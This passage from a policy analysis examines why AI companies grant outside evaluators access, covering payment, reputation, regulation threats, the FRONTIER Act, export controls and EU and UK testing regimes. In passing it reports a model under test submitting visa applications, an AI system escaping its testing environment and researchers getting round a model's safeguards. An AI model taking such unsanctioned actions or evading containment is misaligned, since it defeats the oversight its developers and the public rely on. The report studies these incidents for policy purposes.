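Opening up is also a weaker signal of safety when the company picks the people who will judge it. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to do this, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out an awkward investigator. Transluce will at least publish what further access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make heavy-handed restrictions visible.

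METR, the evaluator Anthropic chose, may not be fully independent of AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. Evaluators without such ties would be hard to find, because the people able to do this work come from a small field. METR's reviews in May and November suggest that the ties haven't stopped it from criticizing Anthropic, but it's unclear from them whether METR would do the same if a finding threatened the company's next model or its survival.

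Goodfire's role is the least useful as a public signal, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. Mowshowitz thinks the role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but a company that recently discussed a sale to OpenAI is still an odd choice of neutral assessor.

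### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly to attack its newest models in search of weaknesses, test its safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, and that it was paying only because neither source existed yet. Anthropic's own standard is that an independent evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that this contract probably doesn't make it strictly dependent, but it still has reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because Anthropic pays it and it relies on Anthropic's product.

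METR has much stricter rules. It takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Without the second rule, people who made their money at AI companies could fund the organization that judges those companies. METR would still struggle to replace the free use of models that the companies provide. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

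METR's supporters include pooled philanthropic funds and UK AISI, so Anthropic's claim that no pooled or government money exists is not quite right. But no fund is large enough to pay for work on Accenture's scale. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit of its kind. Anthropic's share of the Accenture arrangement would come to at least $200 million a year if spread evenly. Donors might pay for a few teams like METR's, but probably not for large teams at every frontier developer. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

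### Starting, deepening and continuing

Companies might have first invited verifiers in even without any benefit to their reputation, because the verifiers were good at finding faults and METR, at least, charged nothing. But a company that only wanted private advice would have had no reason to let the verifiers publish. Letting METR publish makes more sense if companies thought a public assessment would help them with customers, researchers or governments.

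The case that reputation motivated firms is strongest for the increase in the depth of access after the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered public failures, the usual tests no longer reassured people, and Altman matched Amodei's offer within a day. But Congress was examining the incidents in the same weeks, so fear of regulation could also explain the change, and both motives probably contributed.

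Even so, a firm's reputation for openness depends more on what it promises than on the details. A phrase like "employee-like access" is easy to repeat, while few people will ever read the rules on which employees Apollo may speak to. A company can therefore get much of the credit when it announces access, then deliver less. Critics can take away some of that credit, as they did here when NPR reported their complaints two days after OpenAI published its terms. OpenAI responded that it expected to go further in the future, but it didn't widen access at the time.

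There is much less evidence that reputation leads firms to maintain access. Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May, which suggests that one unwelcome finding doesn't have to end a relationship. But OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce run for fixed periods. When a six-week pilot ends, the company can decline to renew it without appearing to withdraw, so it avoids most of the penalty for leaving described in the last section. Anthropic would find it harder to end access quietly, because Amodei promised that access would be ongoing.

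OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, using deeper access, but have not settled the details. By then the Hugging Face breach will be about half a year old, and OpenAI will probably be under less public pressure to agree to generous terms.

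## Do firms open up to head off regulation?

Public pressure on OpenAI may ease by early 2027, but lawmakers could still force it and its rivals to admit verifiers. A company that expects such a law has a reason to admit verifiers first, because a voluntary scheme lets it set the terms and may satisfy enough people that the law never passes.

### How a promise can stop a law

Economists call this preemptive self-regulation, and the best-known model of it comes from environmental policy. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes a game in three steps. Polluting firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers, who want less pollution, then decide whether to spend the time and money to inform themselves and organize politically. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a legal standard. If they don't, the voluntary clean-up stands.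 Firms therefore have a reason to clean up just enough that consumers decide not to organize.

A simplified version for AI shows how much companies would have to offer. Say that a law would secure 60 units of outside checking, that campaigning for it would cost the public the equivalent of 20 units, and that a campaign succeeds with probability p. If companies already volunteer v units, people will campaign only when p(60 − v) is more than 20. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by volunteering:

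v = 60 − 20/p.

If a campaign for a law would certainly succeed, companies have to volunteer 40 units to head it off. If it has an even chance, 20 units are enough, and companies prefer volunteering those to facing an even chance of having to provide 60. If the chance is one in three or less, they can volunteer nothing, because nobody would bother to campaign. Voluntary effort can therefore disappear even when a campaign would have a one-in-three chance of producing a law.

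Companies will sometimes do better to fight a campaign than to volunteer enough to prevent it. If campaigning cost the public only 5 units, companies facing an even chance would have to volunteer 50 to prevent the campaign, but would expect to provide only 30 if they let it go ahead.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in US states. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, since people who already belong to such groups can organize more easily. Firms cut their releases more where membership was higher. This supports the theory, though members may also put pressure on local factories as customers or neighbors. Maxwell and colleagues also give conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off because it spares them a political fight.

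Federal law made factories report their toxic releases every year, so campaigners could see whether the voluntary cuts were real. No comparable law makes AI companies report how much access they give verifiers, so a company might head off a law by promising access and then give much less than it promised.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. Nine more companies joined later. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to help outsiders find and report flaws. But O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

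The companies had good reason to expect rules. In September, the White House (2023) described the commitments as steps for companies to take while it moved "urgently on regulatory action." Biden's executive order in October required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, but it did not require them to let outsiders do the testing.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

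Some of those zeros may only mean that a company did not disclose details of its security, which can be sensible. The high scores also rest largely on what companies disclosed about themselves, so they call for the same caution. Still, an average of about half is low for promises that the companies chose to make.

The next set of promises came in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Four more signed later. Regulation looked close. That same week, European governments gave final approval to the EU's AI Act, and California's Senate passed SB 1047, a bill whose final version would have required yearly third-party audits.

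The companies promised much less than an outside audit. They said they would consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all," outsiders took part in assessing their risks. A company could keep the second promise by explaining that no outsiders had taken part. The firmest commitment was to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a safety framework setting out how the company would identify and manage severe risks. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

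The loose wording also made it hard to show that anyone had broken the pledge. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model, which could be true even if the lawmakers were right.

OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all signed in Seoul, opposed SB 1047, and California's governor vetoed it that September. Their opposition fits the theory that companies offer voluntary checks to avoid compulsory ones. But they could also have opposed the bill for other reasons, such as its liability rules or a preference for a federal law.

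### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the two-page document:

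- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these

This is a firmer promise of outside checking than the earlier two, since every signatory is supposed to have an auditor. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the industry had to police itself. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, under the text, the steps could later become law.

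Congress posed a real but weak threat of regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. A day later, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a general consensus that swift action from Washington was unlikely. The White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself and had already agreed on a voluntary, unpublished framework for testing new models.

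So the companies were not trying to placate a president eager to regulate them. If the accord was meant to head off a law, it had to satisfy voters and members of Congress. After the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That fits the theory, although a company would also want public confidence in order to sell its products.

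The government has since applied some pressure of its own. A task force led by the director of national intelligence now oversees the accord. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that an incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said a model under test had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force then told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility."

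In early December the six companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, so the commitment may require little new work from them. It could matter more at SpaceX and Nvidia, which did not take part in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

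### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main bill that would require outside assessment is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft the two had released in June. That draft also included third-party audits and would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

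Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer. Each tier also carries the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Which developers it covers | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents to the government |
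| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow it |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Retain a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

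The yearly audit would check whether a company follows its own rules, while the licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether those rules are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a company would presumably prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

The bill goes much further on access than the accord. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors and verifiers timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. A company could make auditors work on its premises and stop them from copying anything. But a licensed verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, whereas METR does not usually disclose refusals. The verifier would also send its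 report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes first.

Companies would still choose and pay their auditors and verifiers, but the payment for an audit could not depend on its result. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. Like Bova's payment scheme for auditors, this penalty works only if someone discovers what the verifier missed.

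Unlike California's SB 53, the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. It lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident and makes no exception for evaluations. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. Breaking the bill's reporting or verification rules could cost them up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Even if they did, companies would have a year to arrange their first audits, and licensed verifiers would probably start even later.

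A major obstacle is that the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its targets include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called this kind of override a "non-starter" when the earlier draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But the override may be one of the bill's main attractions for the companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. A company might accept one federal audit to avoid having to satisfy several states.

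### Why a company might ask for mandatory audits

Some AI companies are asking for regulation, which we wouldn't expect if they only wanted to avoid it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the proposals that AI leaders published in July 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would begin with voluntary reviews that could later become binding. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued instead for making powerful AI widely available.

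OpenAI's position is less clear. In September Sam Altman called for a federal framework built on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's plan to have outside assessors examine its safety cases, with time for the company to fix problems before publication. If Congress adopted a similar framework, the law would closely resemble rules OpenAI had already written for itself. A voluntary scheme can therefore help a company shape a law that it doesn't expect to prevent. Meanwhile, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that favors a light national framework over separate state laws.

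A rule that binds everyone can suit a company that already does most of what the rule requires. Suppose one company spends 10 a year on outside checks and its rival spends nothing. If a law then requires checks that cost 12, the first company pays 2 more and its rival pays 12 more. Both now pay the same amount, so the law removes the disadvantage the first company had accepted by acting alone. The same applies to time. A company that already lets evaluators test its models for a month before release would lose nothing if its rivals had to do so as well.

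Compulsory audits would also make candor less risky. If every large developer had to publish an audit, readers could compare the audits, and no company would stand out just for letting a verifier in, as Anthropic did in November.

Smaller companies suspect a less attractive motive, which is to limit competition. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they worry safety frameworks could entrench the leading companies, because customers might prefer models with government approval. Their complaint was about the White House testing framework. It applies less well to the FRONTIER Act, which would place its heaviest duties on the very largest developers and exempt most start-ups. Anthropic would probably gain most against other large companies that now allow less access.

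None of this shows that Amodei is insincere. A leader who really feared an AI catastrophe would also want the rule to cover rivals, since checks at one company do little to reduce the risks from another. A company would give more convincing evidence of sincerity by supporting a rule that burdened it more than its rivals.

### Fear of law, fear of accidents or real concern

The threat of American regulation has faded once already. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Companies stayed open afterwards, which suggests that heading off American rules was not their only reason for opening up. METR went on publishing evaluations of OpenAI's models through 2025, and several companies published their Seoul frameworks after the revocation. But some of the access was limited, as it was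 for the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies also still faced the threat of regulation, because the EU's AI Act was coming into force and California passed SB 53 in September 2025.

Firms then gave outside verifiers much deeper access in the autumn of 2026, even though few people expected Congress to act soon. The break-ins explain the timing better than the bill does, but their effects are hard to separate because an accident makes a law more likely. When Representative Erin Houchin helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, she cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. In the model above, an incident like this raises p, which increases the amount that companies have to volunteer.

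Publication is one way to tell the motives apart. A company that fears another accident wants verifiers to find its weaknesses but can keep the results private, whereas heading off a law requires something voters and legislators can see. The accord's promises are highly visible but barely specify how deep access must go, which suggests that politics played a large part in them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks different because it gives METR more access than the accord calls for, and Amodei promised it more than two weeks before the signing.

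If the threat of law fades again, companies that opened up to prevent one should reduce access at about the same time, probably by narrowing its scope or not renewing contracts. Companies that fear accidents would keep verifiers while the last accident was fresh in memory, let access lapse after a quiet year, and invite them back after the next breach. Sincerely concerned companies should deepen access as their models become more capable, whatever Congress does. Their employees may also support them, since more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition in July asking Washington to build tools for slowing AI development.

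The first months of 2027 may provide some evidence. If the FRONTIER Act lapses and no comparable bill replaces it, companies will have less reason to fear a federal audit. If OpenAI then gives Transluce the deeper access it intends for their planned second phase, without a new incident to prompt it, fear of Congress will be a much weaker explanation for OpenAI's openness.

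## When is access the price of entering a market?

A government that controls a market AI companies want to sell in can get access to their models by making inspection a condition of entry, sometimes without a new law. A company that refuses loses those sales. A large customer can likewise make inspection a condition of its purchases.

### How much inspection a market can buy

Suppose a new model earns the same profit every month for T months, until a rival overtakes it. A gatekeeper that controls a share s of the company's sales wants to inspect the model before release, which would delay the launch everywhere by d months. If the company refuses, it can launch at once but loses the gatekeeper's market. It does better to accept if:

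sT > d, or equivalently s > d/T.

If the model has six months before a rival overtakes it, a one-month inspection is worth accepting only from a gatekeeper that controls more than a sixth of the company's sales. The threshold rises to half for a three-month inspection and falls to about 8% for a two-week one.

Smaller markets have more leverage if the company can sell elsewhere during the inspection. The company then loses one month of sales in the gatekeeper's market if it accepts inspection, and all six months if it refuses. But a government that fears a model could help hackers wants to inspect it before it is released anywhere. The delay also costs the company less than in the example if inspectors can work while it finishes its own tests.

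Inspection is worth less to the company if the government might block the model anyway. Suppose the model would earn six months' profit if it were never blocked, and inspection would use up one of those months. If an uninspected model has a 50% chance of a worldwide block, a company that refuses inspection can expect three months' profit. If inspection cuts that chance to 30%, the company can expect 3.5 months' profit and should accept. If inspection cuts it only to 45%, the company can expect 2.75 months' profit and should refuse.

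### The 30-day window

The US government was testing frontier models well before it tied testing to market entry. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

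President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, built on these agreements. It calls for a classified process to measure how good models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners," who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release, which may come well before the public launch.

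An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies had good reason to contest the limit, because in the example above, cutting it from 90 days to 30 lowers the share of sales a gatekeeper needs from a half to a sixth.

The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the House Republican Policy Committee describes the scheme as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the president would have needed authority from Congress to make the scheme compulsory, and the order cites none.

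Tillipman argues that the government can use its purchases to compel AI companies to participate in outside verification. An agency can require participation for a contract, or it can give higher scores to bidders who took part. Higher scores may be more powerful at first, because companies change their behavior before anyone announces a requirement. Contract terms can also apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. The Department of Energy, for example, already has a contract clause on "unbiased AI" that binds subcontractors at every level, so a developer could face federal terms because a contractor uses its model.

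AI companies had recently seen how a dispute with the government could threaten their federal business. After a contract dispute earlier in 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, though a court temporarily blocked both measures. When the June order came, OpenAI promised within days to comply, and Anthropic praised the order. Fear of losing federal business was probably not the only reason, since the framework's terms had not yet been written and companies that cooperated could expect to help write them.

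### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

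The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could write the same code. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1.

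This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a reason to play down the flaw. But Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that good, it is hard to see why the models had to be withdrawn for 19 days. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

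As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for the testers' research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. This is the closest the AI industry has come to openly exchanging access for market entry, though some of what Anthropic promised was already under way and the new filter may have mattered more.

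The episode also gives companies a reason to doubt that granting access will secure entry to a market. Anthropic had let the government test its models for nearly two years, and the government blocked two of them anyway.

OpenAI soon accepted limits too. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The company objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default," according to the analysis firm RANE (2026). The government cleared a broad launch about twelve days later.

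### Licensing in practice

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the government says it doesn't license models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration now does what a licensing authority would do. It decides what standards powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that the president controls releases without public rules or authority from Congress.

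Critics on the right also describe the result as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary licensing regime, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it "de facto licensing."

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration says it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, a position the vice president repeated on the day of the White House accord. A company can decline the review without breaking any law. But the June order gives companies no rights they can enforce, whereas an ordinary licensing law would at least tell them what they had to show and how to appeal.

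A company might still win in court. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit for AI models, partly because the Trump administration itself scrapped a rule in 2025 that would have made model weights a controlled item. But a model with a six-month lead could lose most of its value before a court ruled, so even a company with a strong case has a reason to negotiate.

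The government finished its review framework by August 1 and briefed selected companies on it, but declined to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text a month later, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

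Officials generally left smaller firms and open-source developers out of the briefings, which gave the smaller firms a particular reason to object. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the text. They argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful developers. A large company that has seen the terms can plan its releases around a review, while a start-up has to guess what the government will want. Semafor reported industry fears that firms left out of the briefings might not opt in, so the government could end up seeing fewer models.

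The best argument for secrecy is that attackers would learn from published criteria what the government doesn't check. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* responds that the government could publish who conducts the review and how long it takes without publishing the tests. That seems right, and publishing those details would address most of the smaller firms' complaint.

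The public may learn very little from this kind of access. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. By contrast, the public could read METR's reports on Anthropic, though they were heavily redacted.

### What Europe asks for

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them for "systemic risks," meaning harms serious enough to affect society as a whole, and reduce those risks. The Act itself does not require them to hire an outside evaluator.

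That expectation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to test these models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a large loophole because few organizations can do this work.

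Under the Code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means. Appropriate access can follow "best practice," "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, terms that Charnock and colleagues match to their three access levels. On that reading, a company that offers only the most limited level could still claim to follow best practice, though the Commission might interpret the requirement more strictly.

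Signing the Code means somewhat less paperwork and more legal certainty, because the Commission judges signatories mainly on whether they follow it. Other companies must prove another way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more questions. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta could still sell in Europe, where companies must comply with the Act but do not have to sign the Code.

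Signing the Code did not by itself guarantee outside testers much access either. Anthropic had already signed when it gave them less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules then.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a company and, if these do not settle whether the company complies, evaluate its model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including its source code. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company, including for refusing access for an evaluation, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

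The Commission can carry out these evaluations while the model is on sale, so they do not have to delay a launch. In the terms of the earlier example, d is zero. The company still has to spend staff time and risk exposing secrets, but it keeps its lead over rivals. The Commission can therefore ask for deeper access than it could if every inspection held up a release.

### How Britain gained, lost and regained access

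Britain has a much smaller market and no comparable law, so it has had to persuade companies to give it access to their frontier models. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country early or priority access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release.

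The companies were slow to follow through. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the British institute test their newest models before release, while Google DeepMind had given it some access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the institute in the United States, its home country. His reasoning fits the theory that companies give access to the governments with the most market power.

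Access improved soon afterwards, though Britain had passed no law to compel it. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Later that year it worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Market power explains this poorly. If Britain accounted for 3% of a company's sales, the threat of exclusion would get it only five or six days of delay in the earlier example. That is close to what UK AISI got with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Apollo got the same and controls no market. A better explanation is that both offered expert testing that the companies could use to fix their safeguards. UK AISI also has a government's knowledge of the people who might misuse a model, which few private evaluators can match.

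In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only selected American organizations could use the model at first, according to the Turkish newspaper article *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* (Oral, 2026). Anthropic therefore had no British customers to serve, so refusing to submit the model could not cost it entry to the British market.

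Anthropic was still willing to give some outsiders access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on September 9, as the refusal made news, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the security incidents at OpenAI. But British observers feared that the US government would soon be the only one reviewing frontier models. Britain has a stake in such reviews even when nobody there can buy a model, because a hacker who steals it can attack British hospitals from anywhere.

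Those fears looked justified two weeks later, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them. It said this was "because they're American companies," according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It's unclear whether the American framework had also influenced the first refusal. Because the framework is secret, it's not known whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

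The interruption was short. On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its access to models before release, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. On December 1 the institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. With their safeguards off, both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI must have given the testers special access to run the models this way.

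Free expert testing is the more likely reason that Britain first got access and then regained it, but it did not protect that access when the American government objected. Washington can interrupt a company's sales around the world, as it did in June, and Britain can't make a comparable threat. UK AISI's access is probably secure only as long as the White House does not object.

### Certificates for business customers

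Private buyers can also require a check before they buy. Many large companies won't buy software that handles their data until the supplier shows them an audit report or certificate. Two common ones are SOC 2, an accounting firm's report on how a supplier protects data, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

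Both are shallow compared with a frontier evaluation.

| Check | Main question | What the examiner usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 (Type 2) | Did the supplier's controls over data work throughout a set period, often three to twelve months? | Policies, system settings and samples of records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Does the company have an organized way of managing the risks of its AI? | Policies, risk assessments and interviews with staff |
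| Testing by UK AISI | Could this model help someone do serious harm? | The model itself, sometimes with its safeguards off |

An auditor can award the ISO certificate without trying to make a model misbehave. The audit would show whether someone at the company is responsible for assessing dangerous capabilities, but probably not whether that person's assessment was right. Auditors examine records and staff, which many model evaluations don't cover, but they ask mostly about procedure.

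Companies readily accept these audits because they cost little relative to the revenue they bring in. One audit can satisfy thousands of customers, and it covers the organization over a period, so it doesn't delay each new model. The auditor also has little need to see the company's most valuable secrets.

Government review could become a credential of this kind. Tillipman describes a federal law that required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities could use. Suppliers had to document that their products complied, and other public and private buyers then began asking for the same documents. But the National Security Agency's "covered" designation marks a model as risky, and the test behind it is classified. A bank could learn that a developer had taken part in the review without learning how the model had performed.

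Even a buyer with a lot of bargaining power may not ask for tests of dangers that mostly threaten other people. A bank wants to know that a chatbot won't leak its customers' records, because it would have to pay for the leak. It has little reason to pay more for a model that outsiders have tested to see whether it could help someone attack a power station, because the harm from an attack would fall mostly on others.

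## Does an outside check protect a firm in court or supply evidence against it?

Customers may not ask about dangers to other people, but the victims could sue the developer. An outside check might help the developer show that it had been careful, or help the victims show that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

### How a check can help

Most lawsuits over accidental harm turn on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A person is careless if they skip a precaution when:

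B < PL,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a competent evaluator looked for a danger and found it remote, a jury is more likely to accept that the developer had good reason to think P was small. But this doesn't settle the case, because American courts have long held that a whole industry's normal practice can be careless.

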